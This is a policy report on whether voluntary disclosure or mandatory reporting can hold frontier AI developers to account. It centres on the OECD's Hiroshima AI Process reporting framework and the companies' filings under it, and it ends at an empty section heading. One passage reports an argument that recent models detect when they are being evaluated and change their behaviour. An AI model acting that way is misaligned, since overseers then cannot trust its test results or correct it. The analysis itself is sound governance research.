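# Voluntary Disclosure and Mandatory Reporting as Means of Holding Advanced AI Developers to Account

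## What accountability means and the forms disclosure can take

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They tell outsiders a fair amount about how they test their models, which dangers they look for and what has gone wrong after release, some of it by choice and some because the law requires it. Many publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, and also report on the tests they ran before a major release.

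Disclosure means making information about a company's conduct or systems available to outsiders. It is voluntary when no law requires it, even if the company has signed a pledge or joined an international scheme. Mandatory reporting is disclosure, to the public or to a government, under a law that penalizes failure to disclose. Governments relied on voluntary disclosure at first and have since turned increasingly to law. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about whether anyone can hold a company to account when it decides for itself what to reveal, and about what legal compulsion adds.

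### Accountability as a relationship

People use "accountability" loosely, often to mean good conduct in general. Mark Bovens (2007) wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* in response to worries that European Union institutions answered to nobody in particular. He compared the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning, which later writers on AI have borrowed.

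On this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor, here a company, and a forum, such as a regulator, a court, a journalist or a group of customers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. It first tells the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, why. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, which may well be favourable, and the actor may face consequences.

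Bovens used the word "may" deliberately, because he required only that a penalty be possible, not that anybody suffer one. In his view, this possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Some scholars disagree and think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. The disagreement matters for AI because a voluntary scheme can easily include a report and some discussion of it without any law to punish a company that reports badly.

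The definition allows for voluntary schemes. An actor can impose the obligation on itself, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit, and the consequences can be informal. Bovens gave the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose public image and career were ruined by bad publicity. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement, and parliament can then press the minister to end it. But Bovens ruled out an actor "at liberty to provide any account whatsoever". A company that picks its own topics and could stop disclosing next year seems uncomfortably close to this, unless something such as its customers, reputation or staff makes it feel obliged to continue.

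*Can AI be Accountable? (2025)* describes how accountability might work without a regulator. Customers who know too little about an AI system, or who find that it performs badly, would presumably refuse to deal with its developer. However, *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews, identifies enforcing consequences as the critical bottleneck. Courts, agencies, auditors, the media and the people harmed can all ask questions and pass judgement, but some can impose formal sanctions while others can only damage a reputation. Commercial secrecy obstructs the public, but a body with legal power to demand information can still act.

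*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) turns the definition into tests of information, debate and judgement and applies them to existing arrangements for governing AI. The US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that use AI passed all three. Manufacturers submit evidence before they can sell a device, a database collects reports of harm afterwards, advisory committees ask questions, and the agency can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation. Courts' use of COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, did worse. Trade-secret claims block access to information about the program, and neither its maker nor the courts' jurisdiction has to justify errors in a structured forum. These are one analyst's ratings.

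### Transparency without accountability

A hypothetical developer posts a forty-page safety report on its newest model. In it, the company writes that staff tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon and found the risk acceptable, but it leaves out the results. The company does not reply when researchers ask for them, no regulator has the power to demand them, and customers cannot compare the model with a rival's. Eighteen months later, a former employee reveals that the team skipped half the planned tests. The company edits the web page and faces no further consequences.

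The report provided some transparency, since outsiders learned something from it. But the company did no more than inform them, and nothing made it do even that honestly. If an agency could demand the test results and fine the company for false statements, the company would be accountable for the same forty pages. Without such an agency, the report lacked the kind of audience described in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019), "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

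Disclosure can sometimes produce accountability even when its audience pays little attention. Bovens gives the example of the Dutch and British school inspectorates, which published their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports by complaining or moving their child to another school, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

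### Why sceptics expect disclosure to fail

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limitations of transparency as a way to govern algorithms. Several concern power and attention. Exposure works through shame, so it has little effect on businesses that can endure it. The paper's example is data brokers, which trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness. A firm can also bury one important document under thousands of trivial ones. Even when a firm releases information honestly, individuals still have to find it and make sense of it. Other limitations are technical. Engineers with complete access to a machine-learning system may still be unable to explain a particular error, and the code and data describe the system at one moment while it keeps changing.

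Rost argues that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internal parameters and training logs does not solve the problem. If this is right, even a fully candid developer might have little reliable information to disclose about how its model will behave.

The usual reply grants much of this. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on how much they reveal, cites Ananny and Crawford and accepts that organisations often keep their bad practices until the public or a government presses them to change. It still treats transparency as a prerequisite, because researchers who do not know what developers do cannot describe the effects on society or propose improvements. That seems right. Much of the sceptics' case also concerns looking inside an algorithm, but disclosure can cover corporate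 conduct too. An outsider can understand whether a company ran the tests it promised, or had a serious incident, without understanding the model.

Two American law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), made a broader attack in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They found several hundred statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois that require disclosures, typically by a specialist such as a lender to an inexperienced person such as a borrower. The empirical studies they surveyed showed that such mandates generally fail. They argued that failure is inherent in the method because lawmakers must choose the right information, firms must present it properly, and readers must find, understand and use it, and these rarely all happen together. They also argued that mandates do harm, because the fixed costs of compliance favour large firms over small ones, and because a legislature that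 has passed a disclosure rule may consider its work done and avoid more effective but more controversial measures. They conceded that very simple information can help. Hygiene grades in Los Angeles County restaurant windows, for example, seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to clean up.

The argument grew into a book, and The Regulatory Review collected responses to it in *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015). Charles Howland argued there that the critique is much weaker for environmental, health and safety disclosures, except product warnings. In *Defending Disclosure* (2015), Eric Orts pointed to certified company accounts and greenhouse gas reporting, and added that disclosure can work even without attentive readers, because having to produce the information can push a firm to review its own conduct. In *TMI?* (2015), Bubb called for evidence on which disclosures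 work instead of a presumption against all of them. He cited a study in which posting calorie counts cut the calories in an average Starbucks purchase by 6% but did not significantly improve customers' knowledge of calories.

The most useful reply for AI came from the sceptics themselves. In *Response to Disclosurites* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider limited their criticism to information meant for people deciding on a transaction. They did not object to emissions reports to the Environmental Protection Agency or banks' reports to the Federal Reserve, because the government collects that information in order to regulate. A developer's incident report to a state agency is far more like a bank's filing than like mortgage paperwork. A safety framework on a company website falls somewhere in between, since its likeliest readers are researchers and journalists. The warning about legislatures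 that stop at disclosure applies to both incident reports and safety frameworks, and Orts agreed that lawmakers often choose disclosure as a political compromise. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) also uses the history of nutrition labels to show an "enforcement gap" in rules that require developers to describe their training data.

### The range of schemes

Disclosure schemes differ in how firmly they bind the company. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

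| Scheme | What binds the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted publication | Its own interest | A developer posts safety test results alongside a new model |
| Public pledge | Its word, often in general terms | The commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 |
| Structured voluntary report | Its word, plus common questions that make gaps easier to see | The Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire on how organisations apply a G7 code of conduct |
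| Promise that becomes enforceable once published | Liability for a false statement, with no duty to make one | Safety claims to customers, under laws against deceptive business practices |
| Required self-report | A law with a penalty | SB 53, California's law on frontier developers |
| Required report with an audit | A law with a penalty, plus an independent check | The annual accounts of listed companies |

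Pledges and the Hiroshima questionnaire rest on soft law, meaning agreed principles or codes that guide conduct but that courts cannot enforce. An enforceable promise is also voluntary but has some legal force. If a company tells customers that it tests every model in a certain way and does not, a consumer-protection agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission may be able to treat the claim as deception. This possibility also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep such statements vague.

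This order ranks forms of disclosure by how strongly they oblige developers, which is only part of their quality. A company may voluntarily disclose more than a weak law requires, and an audit against a weak standard proves little. As of mid-2025, audits of frontier developers were still at the proposal stage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that lawmakers in a few states, including Illinois and New York, were considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits.

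### Five questions to ask of any scheme

Bovens asked of any accountability arrangement who must give an account, to whom, about what and why. This report adapts those four questions to company disclosure and adds a fifth about checking.

1. Whom does the scheme cover? A voluntary scheme covers whoever joins, so the most careless company can stay out. A law needs a threshold, for instance the computing power that went into a model or the number of its users, and Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds often imperfect but necessary. They can also spare small firms: New York City's calorie-labelling law, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider note, applies only to chains of 15 or more restaurants.
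2. What must the company say? "We test for dangerous capabilities" and a table of test results both count as disclosure, but only the table gives a reader much to dispute.
3. Who checks it? Verification is a check by someone other than the reporting company that a report is true and complete. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to "trust but verify", with legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside evaluators.
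4. Who receives it? *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) distinguishes disclosure to the public, to governments and to firms that build on a model. It scores only public disclosure, because anyone can then repeat the scoring. A government can receive secrets that a company would never publish, though outsiders then find it harder to tell whether officials act on them.
5. What follows from silence or falsehood? The two can have different answers. A law against deception punishes a false safety claim and leaves a silent company alone, while a reporting law can penalise both.

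### From pledges to laws, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. On October 30 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, directed developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The same day the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, published its Hiroshima code of conduct. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding safety bill than the one he later signed, and asked a group of experts for advice. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. The next month the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body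 of mostly rich countries, opened the Hiroshima reporting framework. The California experts delivered their report in June 2025, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026.

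## How Hiroshima AI Process reporting works and what the reports contain

OECD (2026) describes the Hiroshima reporting framework as the only international framework through which organisations report on their efforts to promote trustworthy AI. An organisation fills in a questionnaire, and the formal process ends when the OECD publishes the answers online. Most of the leading American developers have taken part, as have telecoms operators, consultancies and a Korean school.

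### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process is named after the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, where leaders asked their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. A code of conduct followed in October, setting out 11 voluntary actions for developers of such systems. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, lists their subjects as risk identification, monitoring for vulnerabilities after release, public reporting, information sharing, governance, security, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, work on global challenges, technical standards and safeguards for data. The code sets no minimum standard in these areas, so a company can follow it badly without clearly breaking it.

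In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento agreed to develop ways to monitor how organisations applied the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a G7 working group then asked the OECD to find suitable mechanisms. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in 10 countries and opened the finished version on February 7, 2025, in time for an international AI summit in Paris.

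The OECD's "monitoring" is limited to collecting and publishing what organisations write about themselves, and occasionally summarising it. Officials have been open about this. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to Japan's communications ministry, explained the approach at a University of Tokyo event in November 2025, summarised in *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* by the university's research institute, Tokyo College. Companies report on their own initiatives, which gives users, markets and policymakers access to information about safety. Iida hoped that the resulting trust would produce business value.

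### What a company files

The first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks (8 questions)
2. Managing risks and securing information (8)
3. Reporting publicly on AI systems (5)
4. Governance and the handling of incidents (8)
5. Labelling AI-generated content (2)
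6. Research on safety and on risks to society (4)
7. Benefits to people and the world (4)

The only yes-or-no question was whether the company uses incident reports to help identify risks. Most of the others were open-ended, and some combined several questions. One item on security had five parts, ranging from the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. The last section covered digital literacy and the UN's development goals. It has little bearing on severe risks and made it easy for companies to describe good works.

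Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may file a report if it is based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD set no page limit or format. An organisation could describe one model, the whole company or a mixture.

Arisa Ema's laboratory at the University of Tokyo led the writing of a handbook for Japanese filers. Ema said at the November event that each company decides what to disclose and how. A company can answer "not applicable" to questions that do not concern it, and where it has nothing in place yet, it can describe what it is considering. Ema presented this as realistic because a company with unfinished systems can still report and improve from year to year.

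Before submitting, the filer confirms that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full. The OECD states in the disclaimer on its public register that it does not review, screen, verify or redact submissions. Companies alone are responsible for what they write, and they must leave out confidential material. Recognition under the scheme does not endorse a company's practices or certify that it complies with the code. There are no audits or penalties, and a company that stops updating its report is still listed, with an old date beside its name.

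Filing need not take long. Koichi Takagi of KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, told the Tokyo audience about drafting the firm's answers with tools such as ChatGPT, after replacing "your organization" in each question with the company's name. Takagi said this worked well because the task is to take information a company has already made public and arrange it to fit the questions. Staff then reviewed and adjusted the drafts through internal consultation.

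If that is typical, readers could find most of a report's contents elsewhere, although the report puts them in one place under common headings. The company may learn more by preparing the report. Naohiro Furukawa, who had handled AI governance alone at the Japanese AI firm ABEJA since 2020, said that working through the form had exposed aspects Furukawa had overlooked. The internet company Rakuten found that it could adapt many of its existing IT controls to AI. Both examples fit Orts's point that disclosure can prompt a firm to review itself.

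### Who took part in the first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon joined in October. The total reached 24 by late November and 25 at the end of December, when the Indian IT company Infosys filed, and was still 25 in May 2026.

The fullest outside study of the first round is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published with the Center for Democracy and Technology. It counts 24 reporting organisations, nine of them Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, but three had fewer than ten. This spread suggests that a loose form attracts a wide range of filers. But fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework's design went on to submit a report.

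The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. In the list compiled by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's is the longest, OpenAI's has 30 pages, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10. Page counts are a poor measure of candour because some companies wrote out their answers and others mostly referred to material elsewhere.

### One question, three answers

Within a few days of each other in April 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each filed a document headed *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. In one question in the fourth section, the OECD asked whether the company shares information about incidents with relevant stakeholders "as appropriate", how it does so, and whether it also reports this information publicly.

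OpenAI answered yes, when appropriate, and listed four channels: direct communication with customers, partners or researchers; legal disclosures where required; public posts about incidents with a broader impact; and voluntary exchanges, such as sharing the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It added that it balances transparency against security and confidentiality.

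Google also answered yes. It wrote that it had published information about incidents and its responses on its blog, and it linked to an example. It also mentioned the status page for its cloud services.

Anthropic referred readers to a section of its online Transparency Hub about sharing information on risks and threats. In the form, it added only that it had signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Google cited the same agreement in its answer to a neighbouring question. Anthropic did not say in the form whether it tells the public about incidents.

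None of the three gave a number of incidents, defined an incident, or set a deadline for reporting one. Google's answer is the easiest to check because readers can open its example and see what the company disclosed in that case. OpenAI gives the fullest list of channels but reserves the decision about when to use them, so it is hard to think of a later event that would prove its answer false. However, the OECD's question was itself hedged and did not ask for numbers.

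Anthropic's answer has a different weakness, because it relies on a page that Anthropic can change. In a later version of that page, *Voluntary commitments*, the section has a shorter heading, "Information Sharing on Risks". The new heading is presumably harmless, but someone who follows the reference today cannot be sure of finding the text that the answer cited in April 2025. Nearly all of Anthropic's other answers consist of similar references.

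Companies could be more specific when they chose to. Asked whether it keeps records of how it deals with incidents, OpenAI described investigation logs and reviews that identify root causes and corrective actions, and wrote that it examines these records in internal audits. An auditor with access to the company could check whether that is true, but the public cannot. All three companies answered yes to the form's only yes-or-no question, so their answers don't show how they differ.

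### What researchers found in the reports

The OECD published the first analysis of the reports in September 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) describes the practices in 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms appear to pay more attention to risks to society as a whole and to use more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Companies that serve consumers tend to publish documents about their models, whereas those that sell to other businesses disclose mainly through contracts, which the public does not normally see. Larger firms were testing watermarks and similar ways of marking AI-generated content, but few organisations had adopted them.

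The analysis is a useful overview of what companies report doing. The OECD (2025) went further in its press release, saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the analysis relied on the companies' own accounts, which the OECD had not verified.

University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese companies along with four American firms, about why they took part. *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's website, describes the results. The participants had five audiences in mind: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and their own staff. Some wanted to show they were ready for future regulation, and others wanted to reassure clients. Many valued the work of coordinating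 departments and agreeing on terms as much as the published report. Participants were unsure how much detail to give, and whether to write about particular models or about company policy.

In June 2025 the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports to a meeting of companies and other interested parties in Tokyo. Several attendees objected strongly, fearing that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part and lead them to report for show. The OECD's summary agreed with these objections and added that ranking could penalise honesty.

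This objection has some merit. A crude score would probably reward long and confident answers, and a company that admitted to having no process for some risk would score lower than one that avoided mentioning the gap. But comparison was one of the OECD's stated aims for the framework, and if participants expect credit for openness while resisting any assessment of what they disclosed, the scheme has trouble getting past the first of Bovens's stages. The objectors cannot prevent outsiders from scoring the reports, because they are public, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index already grades developers on their other disclosures.

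Bogen and colleagues found that the reports would be difficult to compare in any case. They read the 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and ran a survey that drew 110 responses. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI to use, while the rest combined the two or took another approach. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. A customer who wants to know which of two companies tests more thoroughly may therefore find that one describes a specific model while the other describes company-wide practices.

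The second problem was that organisations described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark results or anything else that would let a reader judge whether the work was effective. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" and so invited general assurances. On privacy, for example, companies confirmed that they had policies but gave little detail.

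Most organisations also failed to distinguish clearly between measures they had implemented and those they were planning or piloting. Readers can therefore mistake a plan for an existing practice, even if no one has lied. For example, if a company writes that its approach to incidents "includes independent review", an outsider can ask what the review found last year only if it already exists. The flexibility that Ema praised makes this kind of confusion easy. The OECD could fix this with little effort by asking for the date on which each measure took effect.

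Some companies that build the large general-purpose models wrote at length about their frameworks and procedures but stayed vague about how these operate in practice. Others gave brief, uniform answers and referred readers elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues observed that firms under intense public scrutiny may provide less detail, despite having ample capacity to provide it, and may prefer to disclose information through documents they control. Smaller organisations, which had fewer existing documents to link to, more often answered directly in the form.

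The survey is weaker evidence than the reading of the reports because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample is not representative. About half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. People reached this way presumably follow AI policy more closely than most, so awareness among ordinary business customers is probably even lower.

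Bogen and colleagues nonetheless consider the framework a significant advance. They recommended building on it by adding quantitative measures, giving examples of good answers, separating existing measures from planned ones, and showing which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked. They also suggested that companies update their reports after a major incident or a jump in capability instead of waiting for a fixed date. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by publication. These ties do not seem to have softened the specific criticisms, which anyone can check against the published reports.

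### Version 2.0 and who has used it

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on May 28, 2026. A filer now first states whether it develops models, builds applications or deploys AI, and can then focus on the questions relevant to its role. The OECD wanted a simpler form to attract small and medium-sized businesses. It also added coverage of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the seven sections remain, but some questions have changed and multiple-choice answers have replaced some of the free text.

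The OECD's new form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, should help with the first of the problems that Bogen and colleagues identified, because companies that tick boxes on the same list are easier to compare than companies that write free-form answers on different subjects. It is less clear that the form will produce the missing numbers. It has a field for naming the tools and metrics an organisation uses, but a company can fill that in correctly without revealing how its models scored. Ticked boxes also give a sceptical reader even less to question than vague paragraphs do.

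More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by the launch; the Japanese ministry counted 57. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the OECD's list. The OECD encouraged organisations to submit by September 1 to be included in its next analytical review.

By the end of November, the OECD's register held 35 reports dated 2026, more than the first version had received in over a year. Sixteen came from organisations that had filed before, apparently including Google, and 19 from newcomers. Ten of the newcomers were French. No French organisation had filed before, and the change was probably due partly to France's G7 presidency that year. OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere filed as they had promised, and Anthropic filed although it was not on the list of pledges.

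Amazon and Mistral had pledged but did not appear among the 2026 reports. Most of the other organisations on the list were also missing, as only about 20 had filed. The rest may still do so, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. Nine of the 25 organisations in the first round, including SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had not reported again. All but four of the 2026 reports have the same publication date, October 2, so the register does not show who met the September date. The promised review does not seem to have appeared by the end of November.

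### The framework and the five questions

Most of the best-known American developers have filed reports, which is a real achievement for a voluntary framework. But Meta and xAI have not filed under either version, and no Chinese company is on the register. The eligibility rules also exclude organisations in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, although Bogen and colleagues note that three of the 13 are EU members whose position is uncertain.

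The OECD chooses the topics, and the company chooses nearly everything else about what it reports. This is still better than a blog post, because a developer that would never have mentioned insider threats has to answer the question about them or leave a visible gap. The freedom that worried Bovens is therefore limited to what a company says within each topic.

Nobody checks the answers before publication, and nobody is assigned to check them afterwards. Researchers can compare a report with the company's other documents, but the two will agree if the company based the report on those documents.

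Anyone can read the reports, but the framework does not require any particular body to read or judge them. The participants in the Tokyo interviews were writing for five audiences, none of which is entitled to a reply if it finds an answer inadequate. A government or large customer could take on the role of judge by making a good report a condition of its contracts, and Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments and large deployers consider something similar. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the process's partner organisations, welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step towards accountability. In the same statement to G7 leaders in June 2025, reproduced in CAIDP's history, it argued that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and called for enforceable law.

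The scheme does not penalize a company for skipping a question, breaking a pledge to file or never taking part, nor does it penalize one for lying in its report. A company that lied would have broken the confirmation it gave when submitting the report, which would embarrass it and might expose it to laws against deception. But an agency trying to use those laws would first need a definite statement to disprove, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made very few such statements about incidents.

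## The case for company-led disclosure

Supporters of the Hiroshima framework see its voluntary nature as partly an advantage. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), the guide for Japanese filers, lists the absence of formal audits among the benefits for small companies. This view rests on a theory of how openness can improve conduct without a regulator.

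### The virtuous cycle

Yoichi Iida, the adviser to Japan's communications ministry, gave the theory in outline in Tokyo in November 2025. In Tokyo College's summary, the aim was "a virtuous cycle in which trust leads to business value". The argument has four steps:

1. Companies report their own safety initiatives.
2. Users, markets and policymakers gain information about safety.
3. Because of this information, they trust the companies more.
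4. Trust brings those companies business.

This becomes a cycle only if companies keep reporting, and others start, because they expect it to bring them business. For the cycle to improve safety, trust must also depend on how developers act, since otherwise a careless developer with good writers would gain as much from reporting as a careful one.

Companies do file reports, so the first step holds. The third and fourth are empirical claims about how readers and customers react. Salesforce, an American business-software company that filed in the first round, wrote in *Building a responsible AI future* that enterprise customers require trust and responsibility when they adopt AI. Because this is a seller's description of its buyers, better evidence would come from the buyers themselves, for example from contracts that a company won or lost because of what it disclosed.

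Supporters disagree about the third step. Perset, Gealy and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *Shaping trustworthy AI*, wrote that organisations build public trust by disclosing voluntarily. Arisa Ema was more careful, saying at the Tokyo event that producing a report does not immediately generate trust by itself but is one of the necessary conditions for earning it. A company must also explain to society what kinds of AI it develops and how it governs them, and win the understanding of users and business partners.

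Ema's version is easier to defend, but taken literally it still seems too strong, since people trust plenty of companies that have never published such a report. Ema presumably meant trust that a company deserves, in which case someone has to check whether the report is true. In *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) call verification a fundamental prerequisite but suggest leaving external audits to mechanisms outside the framework, so the cycle depends on a check that the framework does not provide.

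### A third way

In the book chapter *Japan's Hiroshima AI Process*, Ema, Kudo and colleagues (2026) present the process as a "third way" between the European Union's binding AI Act and the market-driven American approach. They argue that it combines flexibility with openness, and that it balances "input" legitimacy, which comes from inclusive participation, with "output" legitimacy, which they associate with effective reporting. They think other democracies could adopt the model, particularly those without the power to set rules for everyone else.

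Output legitimacy usually means that an arrangement solves the problem it was created for. On that reading, many published reports would not be enough, and the authors would need to show that the reports make companies behave more safely.

It is also unclear how well the model would work in other countries. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) explains why companies in Japan tend to follow non-binding guidelines. They know that ignoring a guideline could damage their reputation, lose them government support or bring stricter regulation later. Leading companies also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. These are consequences in Bovens's sense, even though no court imposes them. The OECD has no comparable influence over a developer in California. Supporters could reply that other governments can build similar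 relationships with industry, but this would take time, and Yoshinaga attributes much of Japan's success to its institutions and culture.

### What business groups say

Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) called the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. The group, which represents business at the OECD, welcomed a common format that companies could use at their own discretion, and expected it to make their measures against risk easier to compare. The first round of reports showed that this discretion makes comparison harder.

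*Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a World Economic Forum playbook written with the consultancy Accenture, advises companies to develop reporting early because governments are beginning to require it. But its case study of the Hiroshima process concludes that commitments to voluntary frameworks "alone are insufficient" and probably also need other instruments. The playbook distinguishes between what a company promises, what it reports about itself and what it can substantiate, for example through certification or testing that a third party controls. Hiroshima reports fall into the second category.

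Two of the Forum's staff, Callegari and Alaamer, were more optimistic. In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, they cite the playbook as showing how transparency through voluntary reporting can strengthen trust, competitiveness and reputation. Ando (2026), who heads the San Francisco office of Japan's trade-promotion agency, wrote that voluntary governance had spurred innovation in Japan but that stronger transparency and enforcement would help ensure lasting accountability.

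Even sympathetic writers seldom claim that voluntary disclosure is enough. A more defensible position is that it does some things better than a law would, and several arguments support it.

### Expertise

A developer knows more than any official about how it built a model, what its tests found and which risks worried its staff, so it is best placed to say what matters. Bogen and colleagues add that a report on a whole organisation can reveal things that documents about a single model do not, such as who makes decisions and how the company ranks risks. The Forum's playbook recommends custom tests over generic benchmarks because risks depend on how a system is used.

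A company that knows its own weaknesses also knows what to leave out of its reports. This knowledge is a reason to have companies write the reports, as most reporting laws do, but it does not show that reporting should be optional.

Defenders of voluntary disclosure can answer that legislators may ask the wrong questions, and that companies with a free hand can describe risks that no statute anticipated. This is plausible for a new technology, but a mandatory form could also leave room for matters the company thinks important. Companies' expertise is also uneven. Bogen and colleagues found that niche providers often have little insight into the models they build on, so they struggled to answer questions about data quality or risk mitigation. The defenders' case also needs evidence that companies use their freedom to volunteer unwelcome facts.

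### Speed

*From "black box AI" to operational AI transparency*, a post in the business section of the OECD's AI website, argues that voluntary approaches can be "agile and adaptive" in a way that legally binding reporting cannot. The dates give this some support. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. The OECD opened its questionnaire in February 2025 and 15 months later launched a simpler version that added coverage of AI agents.

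The post compares the framework to the bodies that coordinate the internet, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose technical standards nobody is legally obliged to follow. But a company that ignores the internet's common protocols cannot easily connect to anyone else, whereas a developer can ignore the Hiroshima questionnaire and keep selling its models. The post also likens Hiroshima reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large financial institutions. This is an odd comparison for a voluntary scheme, because the law requires banks to make those disclosures.

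Updating a report can also erase the record. According to the handbook by Ema and colleagues, when a company revised its report, the OECD's site no longer showed the earlier version. They proposed keeping old versions and marking changes. Otherwise, a reader cannot easily tell whether a company has quietly dropped a commitment.

A legislature can reduce the delay in updating reporting rules by setting the basic duty to report in law and letting an agency revise the details. Supporters of voluntary disclosure could fairly respond that agencies are slow too, and that companies have less reason to fight over a form they can decline to fill out. But the speed of the answers is what matters, because the public learns nothing from a new question about AI agents until the companies that build them respond.

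### Reach

Laws are harder to enforce across borders. By March 2026 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the process, had 66 members, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. Callegari and Alaamer see the process as a way for countries that are still building AI institutions to align with shared principles before they regulate. An official in Kenya can read what OpenAI told the OECD, although Kenya is unlikely to be able to make OpenAI disclose anything to it.

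A shared code may also save companies effort. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared AI rules across the G7 and found them highly compatible with the code of conduct. They note that most global companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries, so interoperable rules there would avoid duplicate compliance costs. They also acknowledge that soft law does not guarantee compliance.

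The membership figure counts governments, but outsiders need reports from companies. Satoshi Kurihara, president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, raised this problem at the Tokyo event. He said that governance is led by places such as the EU and Japan, which are relatively weak in the technology, and that whichever company comes to dominate may not follow their rules. Ema replied that a voluntary community is valuable because its members choose to engage and support one another. This describes the participating companies well, but it doesn't address Kurihara's concern about companies that stay out.

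A stronger reply would be that no alternative reaches everyone either. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, but it does not require them to report to the Kenyan or Indonesian government. For most of the world's governments, a voluntary public report may be the only one available. Its value depends on which developers take part and whether their reports contain anything they have not already published.

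### Learning from the work of reporting

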